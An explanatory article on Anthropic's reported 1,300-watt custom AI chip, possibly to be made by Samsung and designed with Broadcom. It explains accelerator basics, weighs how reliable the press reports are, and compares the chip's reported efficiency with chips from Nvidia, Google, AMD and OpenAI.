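# Anthropic's reported 1,300-watt AI chip and Samsung's possible role in making it

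## What is a custom AI chip, and which companies does it take to make one?

In October 2026 the trade press reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is working with the chip designer Broadcom on its own AI chip, which Samsung may manufacture. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* gave the target as about 4,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second (4,000 INT8 TOPS) and a thermal design power (TDP) of 1,300 watts, with a first run of around 200,000 chips.

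### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic that AI models need. A large language model, such as the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables (matrices). To process text, a computer turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions. Each step is simple, and most don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor has far fewer such units and does the same work much more slowly.

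Accelerators do two different jobs. The first is training, which sets the model's weights. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, works out how much every weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Because the errors must be traced back through the model, a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model, and the chips must hold many intermediate results in memory during the step. For a large model, thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange their corrections.

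Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for each new token. Operators reduce this repeated fetching by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Even so, the arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data, and memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) described inference as often the largest infrastructure cost for AI providers.

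### TOPS, INT8 and TDP

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A 4,000 TOPS chip would perform four quadrillion operations each second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second without a break, they would need nearly six days to do as many. Chip makers normally quote a theoretical peak, which they calculate by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per tick of the chip's clock and by the number of ticks per second. Real programs fall short of the peak, sometimes far short, because they cannot keep every unit busy at every tick.

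The number also depends on the kind of arithmetic. INT8 is arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values, usually from −128 to 127. Developers fit a model's weights into that range by scaling and rounding them. If the weights in a table run from −1 to 1, for example, they can multiply each one by 127 and round the result, so that 0.30 becomes 38, which stands for 0.299. Each weight becomes slightly less accurate, but it takes up half the space of a 16-bit number, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller and use less power. A chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is therefore usually lower than its INT8 peak, often by about half, so a TOPS figure is hard to interpret without its number format.

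INT8 suits inference better than training. In the example above, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase a training step that changed a weight by 0.001. Developers therefore mostly train in floating-point formats, which can represent very small numbers as well as large ones.

TDP, or thermal design power, is the sustained heat in watts that a chip's cooling must remove. Since practically all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, TDP is also a rough guide to how much power the chip draws. A 1,300-watt chip would draw about as much power as a toaster or a small space heater, but in a data centre it may run day and night. At full power for 24 hours, it would use about 31 kilowatt-hours, roughly the daily consumption of an average American home.

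### GPUs and custom chips

Most accelerators on the market are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first developed them to draw images on screens, a task that also breaks up into many small independent calculations, and later added circuits for AI. GPUs are general-purpose chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, sells the same chip to many customers, who program it for their own needs. Its flagship Rubin GPU can both train models and perform inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026).

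A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is designed for one customer or one task. Broadcom's fiscal 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) describes ASICs as products built to an individual customer's specifications, and includes the company's custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, in that category.

The argument for a custom chip is that it wastes less. A general product has to suit many buyers, so it rarely suits one of them exactly. SiliconANGLE gave the example of an accelerator with slightly more or less memory than a model requires. The mismatch is worse in inference. According to All About Circuits, GPUs are great for training but notorious for sitting underused in inference, which wastes power, silicon and capital. A company that knows which models it will run can choose the proportions of arithmetic, memory and networking to fit them.

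A custom chip also has drawbacks. The customer must recover the cost of the design from its own use of the chip, and models may change while engineers are still working on it. New software can adapt a GPU to a new kind of model, but it may not be enough for a narrowly specialised chip. Designers can limit that risk by specialising less. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it did this with Jalapeño, the inference chip it unveiled with Broadcom in June. OpenAI (2026) described the chip as a blank-slate design for inference that is flexible enough to work with all large language models.

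The companies' statements don't make clear how much this improves efficiency, and both companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI said early tests pointed to performance per watt "substantially better" than the state of the art. *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name* (Nusca, 2026) reports a more modest claim from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who said the chip was comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Google's TPUs in speed and efficiency.

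There is no sharp line between custom and general chips. Google built its TPU for its own use, but Anthropic now runs its models on it too. Nvidia sells a chip that handles only some of the calculations in inference. It is not yet clear where Anthropic's chip would fall. SiliconANGLE reported in early July that Anthropic had not decided which workloads the chip would run. A month later, it said the chip was likely to be for inference. The reported INT8 rating is consistent with that but does not confirm it.

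### From a customer's plan to a working server

Hardly any company can make an advanced accelerator alone. The work falls into six roles, though one company may fill several of them.

| Role | Contribution | Company named for Anthropic's chip in the October reports |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Workload and architecture | Anthropic |
| Design partner | Layout that a foundry can make | Broadcom |
| Foundry | Processor silicon | Samsung |
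| Memory maker | High-bandwidth memory | None |
| Packager | Joining of processor and memory | Samsung, by implication |
| Server builder | Boards, racks, power and cooling | None |

The customer first chooses the models the chip should run and the speed and cost it hopes to reach. From these it derives an architecture, which specifies how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip has, which number formats it uses, and how it connects to other chips. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in August that the company would co-design a processor with its future language models. The company was also looking for processor designers and for verification experts, who check that a design will work as expected before it is manufactured.

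The design partner turns the architecture into a layout, a complete geometric plan of the chip's transistors and the wires between them. It also contributes circuits it has already developed for other chips, such as those that send data in and out at high speed, so the customer does not have to design them. Morningstar's *Broadcom Inc* describes Broadcom as mainly a "fabless" company, meaning it designs chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to others.

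The split between these first two roles varies by project. OpenAI did the core design for Jalapeño and Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Design & Reuse credits Broadcom with both the design and the implementation of Anthropic's chip. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of co-design if Anthropic sets the requirements and Broadcom does most of the engineering, but nobody has described the split in detail.

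When the layout is finished, the designers send it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Fixing a mistake found after that may require new masks, the plates used to print the chip's patterns, and a wait of months. OpenAI and Broadcom say they went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for a chip of this class.

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. It builds up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon about as wide as a large dinner plate, and then cuts the wafer into individual chips. Some chips have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. A foundry with a yield of 50 percent has to make two chips for every one it can deliver. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The October reports name Samsung and its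 2-nanometre process, SF2, for Anthropic's chip. Samsung and Broadcom also have a separate manufacturing agreement that runs through 2030, according to TechSpot's *Samsung lands Broadcom AI chip deal worth more than $200 billion* (2026).

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and "2 nanometre" is the name of one, not a measurement of anything on the chip. Decades ago, node names roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Foundries kept lowering the number with each generation, although the real dimensions shrank more slowly and some of the gains came from changing the transistor's shape. In the SF2P version of Samsung's process, for example, the gate surrounds the channel through which the current flows, which reduces leakage. Neighbouring gates on a chip of this generation are still tens of nanometres apart. A smaller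 number suggests that a process packs transistors more densely, or runs them faster or on less power, than the same foundry's previous one, but two foundries' "2 nanometre" processes are not necessarily equivalent.

The processor also needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections that let the processor read a lot of data at once. According to the reports, Anthropic's chip would have either 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, one generation of HBM. That is as much memory as 12 or 18 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The reports don't name the supplier. The main makers are Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Samsung is an obvious candidate because it is the only one of the three with a foundry division, as The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* pointed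 out. But a customer can buy its processors from one company and its memory from another.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit. In accelerators, the two usually sit side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring, so data travels millimetres instead of the several centimetres it would cross on an ordinary circuit board. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging, to distinguish it from stacking the memory directly on the processor. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chip would use I-Cube, Samsung's version of the technique, and be produced in South Korea. Samsung would then package the chip too. This agrees with TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026), which had described talks in July about both manufacture and packaging.

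Someone still has to mount the packaged chip on a circuit board with its power supply, fit the boards into racks, connect thousands of chips into a network and remove the heat. Design & Reuse suggests that Anthropic may be using the small first run to test whether a project that needs all this custom infrastructure is viable. The Canadian manufacturer Celestica builds the servers for Jalapeño. None of the October reports names a server builder for Anthropic's chip, but Broadcom, which is already in the project, is a candidate. It sells complete racks as well as chips, and according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* it had by then taken two orders from Anthropic worth a total of $21 billion, the first for racks of Google's TPUs.

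## What has been reported, and what has Anthropic confirmed?

Anthropic has confirmed that it plans to design its own chips and is hiring a team to do it. It has not confirmed that Samsung will make them, that Broadcom is helping to design them, or that any of the figures published in October are correct. The claims about Samsung and Broadcom come from unnamed sources, and it is unclear which publication printed the October figures first.

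More than a dozen articles about the chip appeared between May and October 2026, but most of them repeat one of three reports: The Information's of 2 July, one by the Korean outlet NewsWorks in mid-July, and an unidentified one from early October. Each of these reports counts as one source, because repetition doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

### April and May: a first report and a funding round

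Reuters reported in April that Anthropic was considering designing its own AI chips. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that Anthropic had no dedicated team at the time and had not committed to a design. Anthropic was interested because it needed more computing power for Claude than suppliers could provide.

Samsung came into the story through a funding announcement on 28 May, when Anthropic said it had raised $65 billion in its latest funding round, Series H, at a valuation of $965 billion. The investors included the memory makers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which Anthropic called "strategic infrastructure partners". Another of Anthropic's comments about them attracted more attention in South Korea than the money did. Saleem's *Anthropic's Offhand Mention Of 'Logic Chips' Has The Korean Media Salivating* quotes Anthropic on the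 "critical role" the three companies play "in the global supply of memory, storage, and logic chips". Other versions of the sentence differ slightly, probably because someone translated it into Korean and back.

Logic chips, such as the processor in an AI accelerator, perform calculations rather than store data. Only Samsung among the three has a foundry, so Korean commentators concluded that Anthropic must have had Samsung in mind. The Asia Business Daily called it highly likely that Samsung would manufacture AI chips for Claude.

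The two words were weak evidence for this conclusion. Anthropic was describing what the three companies supply in general, not what any of them would make for Anthropic. Samsung already makes logic chips for Tesla and Nvidia, so the description fits it even if Anthropic never places an order. In May, Anthropic had also not yet said publicly that it wanted its own chip.

Saleem, who writes for the technology site Wccftech, had another reason for scepticism. A few days earlier, Korean media had been just as excited about a possible deal between Samsung and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. On the day Saleem's article appeared, MediaTek's chief executive dismissed those reports and said TSMC remained the company's long-term partner.

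Some later coverage also got the investment wrong. SamMobile (2026), a site devoted to Samsung's products, wrote on 4 July that Samsung had invested $65 billion in Anthropic. The $65 billion was the total from all investors, and the reports don't include Samsung's share. The site described the round correctly ten days later. The mistake matters because an investor with $65 billion in Anthropic would own a large part of the company and could press it hard for orders. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Samsung has such influence.

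### July: talks, then a claimed order

The first report of contact between Anthropic and Samsung came on Thursday 2 July. According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, Anthropic had begun early-stage work on a chip and had held talks with Samsung as a potential manufacturing partner. The reporter, Qianer Liu, cited three people with direct knowledge of the project. They are unnamed, so readers can't judge their motives, but this is stronger sourcing than anyone else has offered for Samsung's involvement.

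Liu was also cautious, writing of what would follow "if" Anthropic went ahead with the chip. According to Constantin's summary of the report, Anthropic had not decided what the chip would do, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and could still drop the project. If that was accurate, the company had no settled performance or power target at the beginning of July.

Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the talks. It told the news site TechCrunch that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its computing strategy, and that it had nothing to add about Samsung. According to TrendForce, Anthropic gave Bloomberg much the same answer and declined to discuss its plans for custom chips.

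Within a day, TrendForce cited a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process and its advanced packaging. Yonhap also reported that Anthropic had not yet reached detailed design, testing or manufacture, and that it was talking to several chip design companies, which implies that it had not yet chosen Broadcom. On 3 July, *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* (박, 2026) also reported that Anthropic was looking at the 2-nanometre process, and cited The Information for the early talks. It is unclear whether the detail about the process came from The Information's sources or from someone in the Korean industry, so it may not be independent evidence.

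Less than two weeks later, on 14 July, SamMobile relayed a NewsWorks report that Samsung had secured a major contract to make Anthropic's accelerators on its 2-nanometre process and to package them. *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) reported the same contract that day and added that its sources said the deal should help Samsung's foundry business grow again.

The retellings differ in how certain they make the deal sound. A day later, TechNews 科技新報's *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026) reported a market rumour that Samsung might win the order. 钟 (2026) gives the fullest account in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺*, writing that NewsWorks had cited industry insiders and that Samsung's foundry division had decided to take the order. Deciding to take an order is not quite the same as signing a contract, though the difference may have arisen in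 translation.

钟 also included Anthropic's chip in a reported backlog of 2-nanometre orders worth nearly 50 trillion won, or about $33 billion at 1,490 won to the dollar. The backlog seems to include possible orders as well as firm ones, because it also lists Google's TPU, and 钟 wrote elsewhere in the same article that Google was still considering whether to give Samsung part of its TPU production. Anthropic's chip could be either, so its inclusion is weaker evidence than it would be if every order were firm.

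A secured order is hard to reconcile with what The Information had reported twelve days earlier. 钟 mentioned both reports without explaining how they fit together. They could both be true if Anthropic reserved space on Samsung's production lines before it had a design, but none of the July articles describes such a reservation. SamMobile said it was unclear whether Samsung would make the chip in South Korea or at its plant in Taylor, Texas, which anyone who had seen a signed manufacturing contract would probably have known.

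### Samsung's agreement with Broadcom

In late July Samsung announced a deal with Broadcom that made the later reports about that company more plausible. The two companies agreed to expand their work together on memory, contract chipmaking and advanced packaging, and expected the business to exceed $200 billion by 2030 (Yang, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, Reuters, 25 July). Samsung said the deal would focus on processes of 2 nanometres and below for Broadcom's products (Fortune, 2026). Broadcom reportedly plans to use Samsung's foundry for its next generation of custom chips and for networking chips (Leong, *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*, 2026).

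If Broadcom designs a chip for Anthropic, Samsung could make it under its arrangement with Broadcom, but it may not. Fortune and the headline of Leong's article called the deal a contract, but the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, according to their press release, which StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026) reproduced. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* pointed out that such a memorandum states what the parties intend and does not bind them as a contract would. Broadcom also makes chips for many customers, and Samsung's statement, as Fortune reported it, was about Broadcom's products in general.

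Leong reported that the memory Samsung will supply to Broadcom includes HBM4 and HBM4E, while the October reports list HBM3E, an older generation, for Anthropic's chip. The chip could still be connected to that supply, since Broadcom can use different memory in different products. But its specification doesn't appear to be simply copied from the July announcement.

### What Anthropic confirmed in August

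Anthropic first spoke about its plans on Wednesday 5 August, when it said it was building an in-house team to design custom chips for Claude, Reuters reported. It was hiring engineers with experience across hardware and software to help design chips and models together, so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently at the scale its customers need. Anthropic had no such team in April, according to Constantin's summary. By July it had hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's custom chip programme.

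In one of the job advertisements, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic described plans to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test new chip designs. These plans give some idea of how the team will work, but not of the chip's speed, power or memory.

Anthropic called custom chips the latest step in a multi-chip strategy and said it would continue to rely on technology from Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia and AMD. AMD was not among the suppliers it had named to TechCrunch a month earlier.

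In its August statement, Anthropic gave no timeline and did not say whether it intended to manufacture the chips itself. Reuters' report on the statement mentions neither Samsung nor Broadcom. Anthropic has confirmed a programme to design chips, but not the 1,300-watt chip that appeared in the press two months later. That chip could be the programme's first product or one of several options under study, and nothing Anthropic said in August indicates which.

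The second error in the coverage is in SiliconANGLE's article about the announcement, which dates The Information's report on Samsung to early June, a month too early. SiliconANGLE's own article on that report, dated 2 July, says it was published that day. The Information's report also describes OpenAI's June unveiling of its Jalapeño chip as having happened the previous month. The error is small, but a month matters when OpenAI and Broadcom say they took Jalapeño from first design to tape-out in nine months. Whether Anthropic's dates leave enough time for a design depends on how long each stage takes.

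### Where the October figures came from

The detailed figures appeared in early October. The earliest known article to carry them, *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, was online by 7 October. Its summary gives 4,000 TOPS, 1,300 watts and up to 288 gigabytes of HBM3E memory. The summary also says it has emerged that Samsung will produce the chip, although the headline says only that it "may".

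The next morning the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu published the same figures, along with Broadcom's role, the name of Samsung's SF2 process and the first run of about 200,000 chips. On 12 October Design & Reuse reprinted the opening of an article from the hardware news site TechPowerUp, which repeated these details.

The original source of these figures is unknown. HardverFokusz.hu doesn't name one, nor do DonanımHaber's headline and summary, and the TechPowerUp passage cites only "the latest report". The July retellings of the NewsWorks report cover the process and the packaging but give no speed, power or quantity, so someone evidently published or leaked the figures later.

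The three articles probably share one origin, because their main numbers are identical and appeared within a few days of each other. Three different insiders would probably have given accounts that differed somewhere. For example, one might have said 1,200 watts or known only the memory size. It makes sense to count the articles as a single source of unknown quality.

HardverFokusz.hu also reported that Samsung would make the chip in South Korea, using Low-NA EUV lithography and I-Cube packaging. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon. Low-NA machines are the established version, and a newer version has optics that can resolve finer detail. The lithography and packaging details add little evidence that Samsung is making the chip, because a writer who already believed it was could have filled in both from general knowledge. Low-NA EUV is the ordinary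 way to make a chip of this generation, and I-Cube is Samsung's own technology.

The location is more informative, because Samsung's Taylor plant was a real alternative. According to 钟, industry analysts suggested in July that Anthropic chose Samsung partly because that plant would begin mass production in 2027. If Samsung makes the chip in South Korea, that explanation is much weaker. HardverFokusz.hu may have had better information, or it may have assumed that a Korean company would use a Korean factory. Its article also discusses the Taylor plant and Samsung's work with Qualcomm on a different kind of packaging, so its source may have been a wider report on Samsung's chipmaking, but this is a guess.

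In August, SiliconANGLE suggested that working with Samsung might let Anthropic use zHBM, a new technique for stacking memory directly on top of the processor. The October reports instead describe the usual arrangement, with the memory beside the processor.

NewsWorks reported in July that Samsung had secured the order, but TechPowerUp wrote in October only that Samsung "may be on the verge of securing" it. Either the July claim was premature or TechPowerUp's writer didn't know about it, so the two reports don't support each other on whether a contract exists.

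### The claims one by one

The table gives the earliest known source for each claim. If a report is known only secondhand, the table also names the article that relayed it. All dates are in 2026.

| Claim | Source | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is building a team to design its own chips | Anthropic, via Reuters | 5 August | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| Samsung will make chips for Claude, judging by the words "logic chips" | The Asia Business Daily | 29 May | Inferred |
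| Anthropic has held talks with Samsung | The Information | 2 July | Reported from three unnamed people with direct knowledge |
| Samsung has the order | NewsWorks, via 钟 | Mid-July | Reported from unnamed industry insiders |
| Anthropic is considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process | Yonhap, via TrendForce | 3 July | Reported; sources not given |
| The chip will use the SF2 version of that process | HardverFokusz.hu | 8 October | Reported; origin unknown |
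| Broadcom is designing the chip | HardverFokusz.hu | 8 October | Reported; origin unknown |
| 4,000 TOPS | DonanımHaber | By 7 October | Reported; origin unknown |
| 1,300 watts | DonanımHaber | By 7 October | Reported; origin unknown |
| 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E | HardverFokusz.hu | 8 October | Reported; origin unknown |
| First run of about 200,000 chips | HardverFokusz.hu | 8 October | Reported; origin unknown |
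| Production in South Korea, with I-Cube packaging | HardverFokusz.hu | 8 October | Reported; origin unknown |

None of these reports quotes Samsung or Broadcom confirming any of the claims. Either company may have said more on its quarterly earnings calls, which the reports don't cite.

### Reasons for doubt and for belief

There is fairly good reason to believe the July talks took place. The Information cited the same three people in reporting that Anthropic had started work on a chip and that it had spoken to Samsung about making it. A month later Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip design team, so the sources were evidently well informed about the project and are more likely to have been right about Samsung too. The talks are also plausible because very few foundries can make advanced chips, and Samsung had just invested in Anthropic.

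The claim that Samsung has won the order is much weaker. It comes from unnamed industry insiders, who may work for neither company, and the October report seems to contradict it. The false MediaTek rumour was also a Korean press story about a new customer for Samsung's foundry. That doesn't prove this claim is false, and Samsung has won real orders, including Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips. But Samsung's foundry has made losses for years, and each possible customer is big news in South Korea, so the press can easily report a deal before the companies have agreed to it.

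Anthropic has not denied the order, whereas MediaTek's chief executive denied his company's supposed deal within days. We can infer little from this difference, because MediaTek had a good reason to speak up: protecting its long-standing relationship with TSMC. Anthropic has declined to discuss Samsung, as a company in negotiations probably would whether the talks were going well or badly.

Broadcom's role is plausible even without the October report. Broadcom helped to develop OpenAI's chip and Google's TPU, it already supplies Anthropic with computing hardware, and it has the memorandum with Samsung. But all of this was public by the end of July, so anyone following the news could have guessed that Anthropic would use Broadcom for the design and Samsung's 2-nanometre process for manufacture. The October report could therefore be right about both without being based on inside knowledge.

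A guess of that kind would not have produced the numbers, which are the new information in the October report and the hardest part to check. Precise figures are easy to invent and can make a rumour sound better informed than it is. Still, some of the details are not what one would expect from an invention meant to impress. The TechPowerUp passage calls 200,000 chips a low volume for a custom design, and gives the memory as 192 gigabytes, or 288 "if the design allows". Those sound like targets for a chip still being designed, which would fit a company that was only hiring its design team in August. If so, the figures could accurately describe Anthropic's plans in October and still differ from the chip it eventually builds.

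## How fast and how power-hungry would the chip be beside its rivals?

If the October figures are correct, Anthropic's chip would be inefficient for its generation. It would perform about 3.1 trillion 8-bit operations per second for every watt, fewer than Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell GPU, which uses an older manufacturing process. The newest GPUs from Nvidia and AMD are also four to five times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. But companies count operations and watts in different ways, and none of the October reports gives the counting method used for this chip.

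### Energy per operation

A watt is one joule of energy per second. Dividing the reported speed by the reported power therefore gives the number of operations the chip could do with one joule:

4,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 1,300 joules per second ≈ 3.1 trillion operations per joule

Engineers usually write this as 3.1 TOPS per watt. Dividing watts by operations per second gives the energy of a single operation, about 0.33 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Only part of that would go into arithmetic. The rest would go into moving data around the chip, into its memory (if the 1,300 watts include memory) and into current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle.

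Both inputs are upper limits, and a working chip usually stays below them. Test results for OpenAI's Jalapeño allow a rough estimate of its utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches on a real program. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip handled 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1, an openly available model. OpenAI based that figure on the chip's 700-watt rating, so one chip handled about 13,700 tokens per second, assuming the count covers both prompts and answers. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performed about 74 billion operations per token, or about 1,020 trillion per second.

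Jalapeño's peak is 13,400 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so it used about 8 percent of that peak in this test. The same calculation gives about 8 percent for Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra system that OpenAI used for comparison. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (Shan, Xie, Nanos and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI ran the tests on an early revision of Jalapeño, and the 13,400 figure is for a later one.

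The arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. OpenAI explained that they are busier when the chip processes a prompt than when it generates the answer. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew at most 550 in sustained use on these tests.

Peak efficiency is still useful for comparing chips, because a chip with a poor peak per watt has to make up the difference in utilisation. In 4-bit arithmetic, Jalapeño's peak per watt is about 1.8 times that of Blackwell Ultra. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.7 times as much work per rated watt on the model DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times as much on Kimi K2.5. One pair of chips isn't much evidence, and OpenAI supplied the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in its laboratory.

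### How counting rules change the figures

Many accelerators can run up to twice as fast when developers set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, because the chip skips those multiplications. Companies call this higher rate sparse and the ordinary one dense. Removing half the weights can make a model less accurate, so the dense rate is usually the fairer comparison. Nvidia's engineering blog lists Blackwell at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second dense and 10,000 sparse. If the 4,000 TOPS in the October reports is a sparse figure, the dense one would be 2,000, and the efficiency would fall to 1.5 TOPS per watt.

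Even manufacturers confuse sparse and dense rates. On the page for its DGX GB300 system, Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for 72 GPUs "without sparsity". That works out to 10,000 trillion per GPU, which Nvidia's blog gives as the sparse rate. A trade reporter working from a leaked figure could easily make the same mistake.

Number formats further complicate the comparison. INT8's 256 values are evenly spaced, so one unusually large weight in a table forces developers to stretch the scale, leaving fewer steps for the ordinary weights. FP8 also uses eight bits, but it works like scientific notation, with some bits giving the number's size and the others its leading digits. Its values are closer together near zero, which suits the weights in most models. FP4 works the same way with only four bits. To limit the loss of accuracy, Nvidia's version gives each block of 16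 numbers its own scale, and Nvidia reports results that are often within about 1 percent of FP8's.

Most chips run FP4 at least twice as fast as FP8, so comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed can be badly misleading. In dense FP8, Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, reaches 17,500 trillion operations per second, about 4.4 times the reported speed of Anthropic's chip. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50,000 trillion, is more than 12 times the reported speed, but it is for sparse FP4.

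INT8 is becoming less popular. By Nvidia's specifications, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has the same peak speed in INT8 as in FP8, but the equivalent Blackwell Ultra rack reaches only 24,000 TOPS in INT8, a thirtieth of its FP8 rate. Nvidia gave up INT8 speed to make room for faster FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Wccftech published a table that gives Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, an even lower INT8 rate of 18,000 TOPS per rack, or 250 per GPU. Anthropic's chip would be 16 times as fast as Rubin in INT8, but the comparison means little because Rubin's buyers will use FP8 and FP4 instead.

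Companies also measure power differently. Nvidia gives the maximum power of the GPU, AMD has often given total board power, and OpenAI used the rating of the package, which holds the processor and its memory. A complete server also needs power for ordinary processors, network equipment and pumps or fans. Design & Reuse reports 1,300 watts "per chip", which could mean the processor alone or the whole package.

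### The rivals' figures

The table gives peak dense throughput in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Companies use FLOPS instead of TOPS for floating-point operations but count them the same way. A blank cell means the maker's specifications don't give the figure. Anthropic's 4,000 TOPS is assumed to be dense, which is the reading more favourable to the chip.

| Chip | Year | Process | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Power (W) | 8-bit peak per watt |
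|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chip (reported) | | Samsung SF2 | 4,000 (INT8) | | 1,300 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | TSMC 4NP | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 4.2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | TSMC 4NP | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,400 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | TSMC 3 nm | 17,500 | 35,000 | | |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 2025 | | 4,600 | | | |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 2026 | | | 12,600 | | |
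| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 2026 | | | 10,100 | | |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 3 nm | 2,520 | 2,520 | | |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | TSMC 2 nm and 3 nm | 20,100 (5,000 in INT8) | 40,300 | | |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 2026 | TSMC 3 nm | | 13,400 | 700 | |

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives Ironwood's speed only as a total of 42.5 exaflops for 9,216 chips and doesn't name the number format. The table's figure for Ironwood is that total divided by 9,216, on the assumption that the format is 8-bit. The speeds of the two newer TPUs come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, which also reported that TSMC "apparently" makes at least their compute dies on a 2-nanometre process.

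Among the rivals, only Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra have both an 8-bit rate and a power figure. Blackwell does 35 percent more 8-bit operations per watt than the reported chip, and Blackwell Ultra does 16 percent more. Even Hopper, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, comes close to the reported chip. Nvidia lists it at 2,000 trillion dense FP8 operations per second at up to 700 watts, or 2.9 trillion per watt. Blackwell runs INT8 as fast as FP8, so the choice of format doesn't explain its lead.

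A 2-nanometre chip should do much better than this. Foundries usually advertise that each new generation uses at least a quarter less power at the same speed, and Blackwell's process is two generations behind. If arithmetic, wiring and memory all used a quarter less power at each step, Blackwell's 4.2 would become about 7.4. That is only a rough guide, since memory improves more slowly than logic and Samsung's generations may not match TSMC's.

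Rubin also appears to be more efficient than Anthropic's chip. Shan and colleagues estimate that each of its two processor dies draws 900 to 1,150 watts, or 1,800 to 2,300 watts per GPU. At that power, it would do between 7.6 and 9.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. By Nvidia's figures, which don't depend on that estimate, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined FP8 peak of 700 million trillion operations per second. That is 7 trillion per watt, even after counting the power of everything else at the site. The GPUs may not all be able to run at peak together within 100 megawatts, but Rubin would still have more than twice the reported efficiency of Anthropic's chip.

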